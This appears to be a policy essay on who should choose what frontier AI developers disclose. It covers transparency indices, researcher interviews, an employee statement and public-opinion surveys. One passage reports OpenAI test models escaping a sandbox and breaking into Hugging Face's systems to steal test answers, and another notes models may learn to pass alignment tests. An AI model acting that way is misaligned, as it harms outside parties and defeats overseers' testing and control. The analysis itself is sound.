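# Who should decide what AI developers tell the public

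## What AI developers disclose and who chooses it now

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each knows far more about its own models than anyone outside does, including what data it trained them on, which safety problems came up during development and how the models performed in internal tests. A hospital buying AI software, a legislator drafting an AI law and a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot all need some of this information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where one party knows things that others need for their decisions.

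AI developers know more than any outsider could read, and publishing some of it would do harm, so someone must choose what to disclose. These choices amount to a disclosure agenda, a list of what a developer should reveal, to whom, and in what order of priority. At present, developers write most of that list themselves.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, identifies information asymmetry as one of four broad obstacles to managing the risks of AI. Its main example is training data. Companies usually limit what they share about this data, and they can have legitimate reasons to do so. They may want to protect intellectual property, keep a lead over competitors or make a model harder to attack. Withholding these details can also hide the use of copyrighted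 or unlicensed material, and it makes safety work harder. Developers can filter the data to keep a model from learning some dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, but an auditor who does not know what the data contained has trouble judging whether they did.

Outsiders cannot get around limited disclosure by building their own copy of a leading model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Outsiders therefore know least about internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model before or without public release.

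### The channels of disclosure

Much of what the public learns about AI comes from documents whose contents the developer chooses. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers, journalists and business customers read system cards, but few end-users, the people who use an AI product without building or regulating it, know about them. A developer may also disclose less about a newer model than about an older one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how OpenAI's system cards for two models described the enforcement of its usage rules. It found that the company described human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans for GPT-4, but gave much less detail for the later model o3.

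A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each company chooses the risks, the thresholds and the promised responses, and can revise them later. The frameworks are mainly for readers in government and safety research. According to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a third-party review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

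Developers also publish studies of how people use their products. Anthropic has released findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks that people give its model Claude. Economists and journalists draw on such studies, but only the company holds the conversations, so it decides what to count. Companies also issue threat intelligence reports on misuse they have detected. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses one that Anthropic issued in September 2026, whose cases include a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic writes these reports for governments, cybersecurity teams and other AI developers. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to decide who their other disclosures are for, too, and which decisions each might inform. Both have a stake in the matter because Wallace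 works for Partnership on AI, which has its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients.

People outside the company set the required topics for two other kinds of disclosure, reports to regulators and securities filings. Legislators decide what goes into reports to regulators, and officials are the first to read them. California's frontier AI law is one source of these reporting duties, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines its implementation a year after its passage. In securities filings, a company that offers shares to the public must disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company's managers and lawyers decide what meets that test, and investors read the filings.

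Staff statements are the least orderly channel. Individual employees choose what to disclose in essays, interviews and resignation letters, subject to any confidentiality duties, and the press reports it to the public. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry had come to favour slowing AI development soon because they feared that humanity could lose control of it. Readers learn from such statements what insiders believe, but often not the evidence behind those beliefs.

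### Who knows, who chooses, who receives and who can check

Disputes about transparency often conflate four questions: who knows a fact, who chooses whether to release it, who receives it, and who can check it. Each question can have a different answer. When a developer reports a high score for its new model, for example, the staff who ran the test know how they got the score, the company chooses to publish it, and anyone with an internet connection can receive it, but hardly anyone can check it. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed in 2025, 12 published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or had memorized them.

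Developers sometimes lack information that another party has, and a duty to disclose does little good when it falls on someone who does not have the answer. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from their customers about how intensively and for what purposes the models are used. A developer that rents computing power may need its cloud provider's figures before it can state its energy use. In other cases, nobody has the information yet. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

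Companies choose what to disclose, and they give reasons for what they withhold. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of training data could help attackers poison that data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave the same stock sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of 100 items. Some of these reasons may well be sound, but each company decides that for itself, and an outsider would need the withheld facts to dispute the decision.

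A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The three most open companies in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want assurances about it, whereas consumers have less direct use for information such as a description of training data. The sample is small, though, and Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same business-focused group, scored only 39 out of 100.

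Cotra argues that outside auditors have too little to audit, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could confirm or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or one that learned in training to pass the test. Publishing more would not settle that by itself, because people would first have to agree on what a checkable claim looks like.

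### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best available measure of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began in 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses, and frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about its flagship model, and give it one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail.

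In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model's design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

Two team members independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then see their scores and can reply, often with corrections or new disclosures. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

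| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team compiled the other six |

These averages do not form a clean trend. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept the first edition's indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public material. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise. The average then fell by 17 points, according to the project page of Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But of the 100 indicators in that edition,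 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine stayed the same, and the team had deliberately made the criteria stricter. For example, companies now had to list the abilities they had specifically trained a model for, whereas a vague description of what it could do had previously earned a point.

The size of the fall therefore means little, but the evidence for its direction is better. Seven of the nine companies that appear in both editions scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. The tougher questions could explain some of the lower scores, but not the cases in which a company stopped disclosing information it had given before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74 per cent of those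 the team approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 per cent a year later.

Developers disclose some kinds of information far more readily than others. In 2025 the companies earned on average 69 per cent of the available points for their acceptable-use policies, 40 per cent for capabilities, 32 per cent for risks, 25 per cent for usage data and 15 per cent for the properties of their training data. Wan and colleagues attribute this pattern to incentives. Good test results help to sell a model, an account of its risks may invite lawsuits, and copyright litigation discourages developers from describing their data. Yet IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so full disclosure in that category is possible. Disclosure may also be easier for IBM, which put the cost of that model at $10 million and has less to protect than a company that spends hundreds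 of millions.

The index is itself a list of what developers should disclose, and academics wrote it. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) drew the indicators from earlier research and public debate, consulted outside researchers, and described the selection as "based on our judgments as experts in this domain". For 2025 the team also had an advisory board of five people with university affiliations: a computer scientist, a legal scholar, a political philosopher, an economist and the head of a nonprofit that develops public evaluations of AI.

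Their choices affect the scores. Every indicator carries the same weight, so a figure for water use counts as much as a test for dangerous behaviour. Developers earn points for disclosure, not conduct. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer that admitted to paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 and did not disclose it would not. The 2023 list included whether users could appeal against enforcement of the usage rules and whether people could seek redress for harm. The 2025 list omits both and has new indicators on whistleblower protection and the company's organisation chart. No indicator covers automated AI research (the use of AI systems to build better ones) or the abilities of models that a company has not released. Wan and colleagues concede that some of their concepts may reflect an American or Western outlook, since the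 whole team works in the United States.

The group of people who write such lists is also small. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the index, helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bommasani and two other members of the index team, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej, were among the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Two meanings of "representative"

The objection that such a group is not representative could mean two things. A representative sample is a set of respondents whose make-up matches that of a larger group. A pollster who questions 1,000 adults, with the right shares of young and old, rich and poor, can estimate what a country thinks, but those adults have no authority to decide anything. A representative body is a group entitled to decide for others, because they chose it or because it was drawn fairly from among them. An elected parliament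 is a representative body even if its members are older and richer than the voters.

A group can have either quality without the other. The academics behind the index have neither and do not claim to. They offer expertise, which is a good reason to listen to them but does not entitle them to decide for others. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* is somewhat closer to a representative body, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had final responsibility for the contents.

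## What researchers at frontier AI companies want made visible

Researchers at a frontier developer work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, so they are well placed to know what it should reveal. Two sources give some idea of what they want: a set of interviews from 2025 about automated AI research, and a public statement that more than a thousand employees signed in July 2026.

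### Interviews about automated AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, and promised them anonymity. Two earlier interview studies, with eight and five researchers, had asked mainly when AI systems might take over AI research and what could slow that down. Field, Douglas and Krueger also asked about the risks and about what companies and governments should do.

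The team had invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. It found seven participants by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Both phrases refer to the idea that AI systems could design better AI systems, which would then design even better ones. The team found eight more participants through workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through participants' recommendations and through contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

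Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier developers, which the study defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four others used to, so fewer than half were current or former insiders. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The abstract describes all 25 as "leading researchers", which is generous.

Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and worked out the main themes alone. For the charts of who held which position, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each participant's view from the anonymised transcript. They did not measure how often a second reader would have agreed with Field's judgements.

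Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. In 18 transcripts, participants reasoned that it would make other risks worse because every dangerous ability would arrive sooner. In 17, they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand it or institutions could respond. But the team had looked for people interested in this subject, and spent most of each interview on it before asking how it compared with other risks. Participants might not have ranked it so high on their own list of risks.

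Many participants also expected companies to keep the models that are best at AI research for internal use. In twelve transcripts, participants mentioned that a release would help competitors. In ten, they mentioned computing power, which is scarce and may earn a company more by speeding up its own research than by serving customers. Participants who expected public release most often cited money. A startup founder said the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a nonprofit called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

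In line with these two beliefs, the transparency measures participants proposed most often included mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its AI research and more visibility into internal deployment. Without these measures, a company could use a model it never sells to automate much of its research, and outsiders would have little way of knowing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does not include either measure.

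The participants did not settle who should receive this information. When they spoke of models staying internal, they generally meant that the public would not get them, though governments might. They also did not settle how to measure automation, a problem that economists have studied in more detail.

### Where the abstract and the results differ

The abstract makes the participants look more united than the results do. It reports that almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency, but the body of the paper gives no count to support this. The body does report that five participants clearly preferred transparency to "red lines", meaning fixed limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. Both statements could be true, because a person can favour both reporting requirements and fixed limits. The interviewers had a question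 about red lines but none about transparency, so the five mostly raised transparency unprompted. It is unclear what the others thought of the comparison.

The figures for internal deployment do not match either. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced systems for themselves. The chart in the results covers only the 20 who gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The abstract's somewhat broader wording may explain part of the gap, but Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure to cite.

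A third mismatch concerns the agenda's purpose. The abstract lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but in the results it appears in only six transcripts, far fewer than the fear of making other risks worse or the fear of falling behind. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that researchers want disclosure mainly to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, which the interviews support only modestly.

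Participants had practical reasons for doubting red lines. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the actual danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but very hard to define. One researcher at a frontier company argued that any threshold set now could look "pretty silly" later and might block harmless progress. Reporting requirements would also restrict that researcher's employer less than a ban would, but self-interest can't fully explain the preference for reporting, since the nonprofit researcher made one of the clearest pleas for mandatory reporting.

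### Company researchers and academics

The participants disagreed most visibly about whether AI systems would soon automate AI research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone from a frontier company said colleagues regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said managers encouraged this. Academics said such talk could make a person look like a crank in academia, and one company researcher thought an academic could lose funding over it.

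Each group had an explanation for the other's view. A researcher who had left a frontier company cited first-hand experience of watching one supposed barrier after another fall. More sceptical participants answered that frontier companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Some at the companies acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave academia for frontier companies, which would produce the same split even if nobody learned anything on the job.

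Later events have favoured the company researchers, at least on the early steps. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic supplied that figure and chose how to define it and when to release it. The kind of requirement the participants proposed would have produced comparable figures from every company.

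### "Pacing the Frontier"

The concern that Field and colleagues heard in private became public on 28 July 2026 in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

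They also do not ask any company to disclose anything. Pacing would still depend on disclosure, because no government could verify that a company had slowed down without knowing which models it was training and how it was using them. At least one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, made this connection. Wolfe wanted to begin with stronger transparency within the United States about frontier training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards. This is close to what the interview participants proposed, but Wolfe was more specific that the information was for policymakers and the public, who in Wolfe's view cannot make democratic decisions without it.

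The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, 1,171 soon afterwards, and 1,324 by early August, when Willison wrote about it. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's saved copy of the first day's list, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. On that day, 267 signers withheld their names. The list also includes people who are not researchers, such as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

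Andrew Trask made the best available estimate of the share of staff who signed, though it is rough. He counted the names on the website and divided the count by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company that day. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
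| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI is plausible, since Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) had put the company's workforce at fewer than 10,000 five months earlier. The Google row is less reliable, because the staff figure seems to cover DeepMind alone, while the list gives most of these signers' employer simply as Google and some work outside DeepMind. The staff figures also include non-researchers, such as lawyers and salespeople. The share of researchers who signed may therefore be well above 4 per cent, but nobody has published the numbers needed to work it out. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it.

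In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a much stronger statement than the 2026 one. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), its signers included six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind, but none of the companies' leaders. The 2026 statement asked for less, had senior executives among its signers, and came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Any of these differences could have brought in signers, so the jump from 15 to more than a thousand does not measure a change of opinion.

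Management's support also makes it hard to treat the statement as staff speaking independently. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) adds that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Axios first reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters the company helped shape the wording. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported the remark as referring to OpenAI researchers instead. The statement is partly a company document if the first account is right, but if the second is right, staff may have written their own appeal and then persuaded their employer to support it.

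The signers agreed on little beyond the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The article also names two nonprofits that helped organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

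Outside the companies, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Others were hostile. The most common complaint among the reactions in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) was that the signers wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Some critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals, and others doubted that China would slow down too.

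Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objected that the statement was too mild. Soares argued that the public could take phrases such as "address emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. If they are right, the statement is flawed as disclosure because it got insiders to sign publicly by leaving out the part of their thinking that outsiders would most want to know.

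### When staff and management disagree

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to let employees criticise them in public. The 13 signers were current and former employees, 11 with ties to OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind. The letter followed news that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company. According to TechRepublic, people who broke these agreements could allegedly lose shares they had already earned, which might be worth far more than their salaries. Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to change the agreement.

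The letter asks companies to accept four principles:

1. They should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by interfering with their shares.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They should allow staff to raise such concerns publicly as well, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
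4. They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would sometimes let an employee decide what the public learns. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, though, staff should use that first. The principle's proponents say ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups opposed a federal override of state AI laws, arguing that it would threaten whistleblowers and the safeguards that insiders had helped to win.

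In 2026 the disagreements surfaced mainly when people left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed four departures from safety, alignment or ethics posts at OpenAI that summer, including those of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics. People change jobs for many reasons, so a departure alone does not show what someone wanted the company to disclose.

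Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning because neither company was acting responsibly. He and his chief executive had both been on the first day's list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", but they disagreed sharply about whether their company should carry on.

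Coxon made public his belief that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he published no internal documents. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals but feared that it would.

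Others at Anthropic confirmed it. The writer Cal Newport quotes Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger gave this opinion without the evidence behind it. Hubinger had not resigned, so at least at Anthropic a senior employee could publicly voice an alarming view under their own name. In 2024, by contrast, every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter did so anonymously.

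### How far to rely on insiders

The 2024 letter makes the most direct argument for listening to insiders. Its signers did not trust companies to share voluntarily everything they know about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks. They concluded that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold a company to account. Reporting laws have expanded since then, but legislators can only require reports on things they have heard of, and insiders are often the first to know about something new.

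An incident from July 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. During an internal test, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. By Nolan's account, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. But only OpenAI could reveal that one of the models was a research prototype it never meant to release. The interview participants wanted companies to report this sort of information about internal models.

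Not all employees have such knowledge. A recruiter who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may know little more about unreleased models than a well-informed journalist, but counts as much toward the total as a chief scientist. Readers also cannot tell how many of the 267 anonymous signers on the first day worked on the models.

The interviewees and the statement's signatories were all volunteers. Most of the people Field and colleagues invited declined or did not reply, and those with strong views on automated research had more reason to accept. The team asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which helps with variety, but the 25 interviewees are still not a representative sample. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has designed an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier companies about their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. It could reach people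 who would never sign a public letter, though they too would be volunteers.

Share ownership is another reason for caution, and its effect is hard to predict. An employee with shares may play down a risk that could bring regulation or frighten customers, but may also exaggerate how powerful the technology is because investors will pay more for a company that has powerful technology. Coxon was addressing the second suspicion when he told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, however, which makes his criticism of that company harder to attribute to financial self-interest.

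Even people with no financial interest can share blind spots with their colleagues. Interview participants often reported that those around them thought much as they did, and the researchers who studied them were not neutral either. David Krueger, who supervised the study, runs a nonprofit called Evitable and told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to systems that are not clearly aligned. Krueger may well be right, but someone with other worries would probably have asked other questions. All the main interview questions were about automated AI research, as was the single request in the 2026 statement. Researchers therefore had little occasion to mention training data, children's safety or errors in medical software, and their silence doesn't show that they think these matters unimportant. Still, the resulting agenda would be of little help to a hospital or a parent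 making their own decisions.

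## How AI researchers differ from the public, and whether it matters

The employees of frontier AI companies who have spoken out mostly want outsiders to learn more about automated AI research and internal models. People of another age, income or background might have prioritized something else. Little is known about who these employees are, because most of the available statistics cover researchers who publish papers, not the staff of frontier companies.

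### Who AI researchers are

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues give the most detailed comparison in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults selected to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They mainly wanted to know whether people think AI systems could come to have feelings, but also asked both groups about themselves.

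| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85% | 48% |
| Aged 26 to 35 | 60% | 19% |
| Aged over 55 | 3% | 33% |
| Left of centre on a left–right scale | 70% | 44% |
| Lowest score on a scale of religiosity | 61% | 33% |
| Use generative AI at least daily | 54% | 19% |

PhD students made up 42 per cent of the researchers who stated an academic position, which helps to explain why the group is so young. The researchers also lived in many countries, so national differences may account for part of the gap in politics and religion. About 45 per cent lived in North America, 33 per cent in Europe and 18 per cent in Asia, and only one researcher lived in Africa. Nearly half of the researchers were originally from Asia.

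Other sources agree on sex and age. *Bridging the Divide* (2025) reports that women make up about 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide, and that workforce data seldom distinguish people by age, race or social class. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes 84 researchers from the community around AAAI, a large AI conference; 84.5 per cent were men, and the average age was just under 35.

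Frontier-company staff are harder to describe, and Dreksler and colleagues suggest studying them separately in future surveys. The closest substitute for such a survey is LinkedIn's data on "members of technical staff", a job title common at AI companies. Men took 82 per cent of these jobs in the United States in 2025, and the median advertised salary in 2026 was $223,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). In Dreksler and colleagues' sample of US adults, fewer than 3 per cent reported an income of $200,000 or more.

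Pay at the frontier companies can be far higher. Fortune (2025) reported that some leading OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported that the company spent an average of $107,000 per employee per month that quarter. That figure is the company's spending rather than take-home pay, and as an average it doesn't show how much pay differs between a star researcher and an office manager.

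The specialists who rank AI risks for policymakers are not much more varied. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 of them, 68 per cent of whom were men. Nearly four in five of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and only nine worked at frontier companies.

### What researchers and the public worry about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. In June and July 2024 they invited almost 100,000 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. About 81 per cent of the respondents were men, and 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. For the public's views, the team relied mainly on a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

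AI researchers and the public most often chose the same three harms from a list of ways AI could make people's lives worse: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

Among AI researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the UK public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought that AI could not improve people's lives at all, but 36 per cent of the public did. Researchers also cared less than the public about whether an AI system can explain its decisions. This matters for disclosure because someone denied a loan by an AI system may want an explanation more than the system's designer does.

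The survey's best-known result comes from an open question that asked researchers for their single biggest worry. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent) were all more common answers. The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers, with "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" counted separately. Adding these three brings the total to about 10 per cent, or somewhat less, since one answer could fall into several categories. A researcher could also take extinction seriously but worry more about something else. Fewer than 1 per cent named a lack of transparency about how companies develop and use their models.

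A smaller and more recent survey found a wider gap. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners from universities and industry with 212 members of the public. It found that 83 per cent of the public thought AI was currently having a negative effect on society, compared with 46 per cent of practitioners. When asked about the future, 77 per cent of the public and 51 per cent of practitioners expected a negative effect. Both groups worried about much the same areas, above all the reliability of information.

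Practitioners and the public were more sharply divided on copyright. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since free access to data can speed up a practitioner's work and career. Training data is also one of the subjects developers disclose least about.

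The size of these gaps is uncertain. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey responses, and 30 per cent of their public sample worked in technology. O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger survey does not show researchers caring less than the public about consent. It found that 47 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of industry researchers wanted companies to obtain explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 per cent of the UK public, a quarter of whom had no opinion.

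For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues extracted hopes and fears from *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people on its 2023 list of influential figures in AI. Only 19 per cent of those people were academics, and 11 per cent were billionaires. Moreira and colleagues then showed 330 US adults, representative by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, pairs of these hopes and fears and asked which one they would rather society spent money on.

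These choices produced a ranking of 40 statements. Making sure that AI upholds human rights came first, and preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. "Promote inclusive and democratic AI development" came 33rd, so participants did not seem to care much about who takes part in it. Influential figures under 38, academics and people who were not billionaires had priorities closest to the public's, while older figures had priorities furthest from the public's.

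The priorities of the women and people of colour on the list were a poor match for those of women and people of colour in the public. If that finding holds up, choosing experts by sex or ethnicity will not reliably produce a group that shares the public's concerns. But the evidence is fairly weak. The magazine had tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so someone may not have mentioned a hope or fear only because the journalist did not ask about it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether men or women in the public sample were more hopeful.

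### Frontier-company staff and the wider field

These surveys make it hard to treat AI researchers as one group. The 2025 interviews included many people from frontier companies, and most participants considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks. Most of the academics surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had more ordinary worries that many members of the public share, such as fraud, fake news and unemployment. Most also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

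O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others in their sample to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their main concern. Of the researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not consider it inevitable.

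The wider field may therefore be closer to the public than frontier-company staff are. But O'Donovan and colleagues collected academics' answers in mid-2024, two years before "Pacing the Frontier", and academics may have changed their minds since. Which group is closer also depends on the question. Moreira and colleagues' participants ranked preventing the destruction of humanity above 34 other aims, so on that subject frontier-company staff may be closer to the public than most academics are.

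The priorities of a disclosure agenda would depend largely on which researchers wrote it. Staff at frontier companies would probably begin with internal models and automated research, while university researchers would probably begin with misuse, misinformation and the origin of training data.

### The argument from unrepresentativeness

The case against letting researchers choose what developers disclose rests on three premises:

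1. Choosing what to disclose involves judgements about what matters, and not only about facts.
2. Expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over such judgements.
3. AI researchers' values differ from those of the public.

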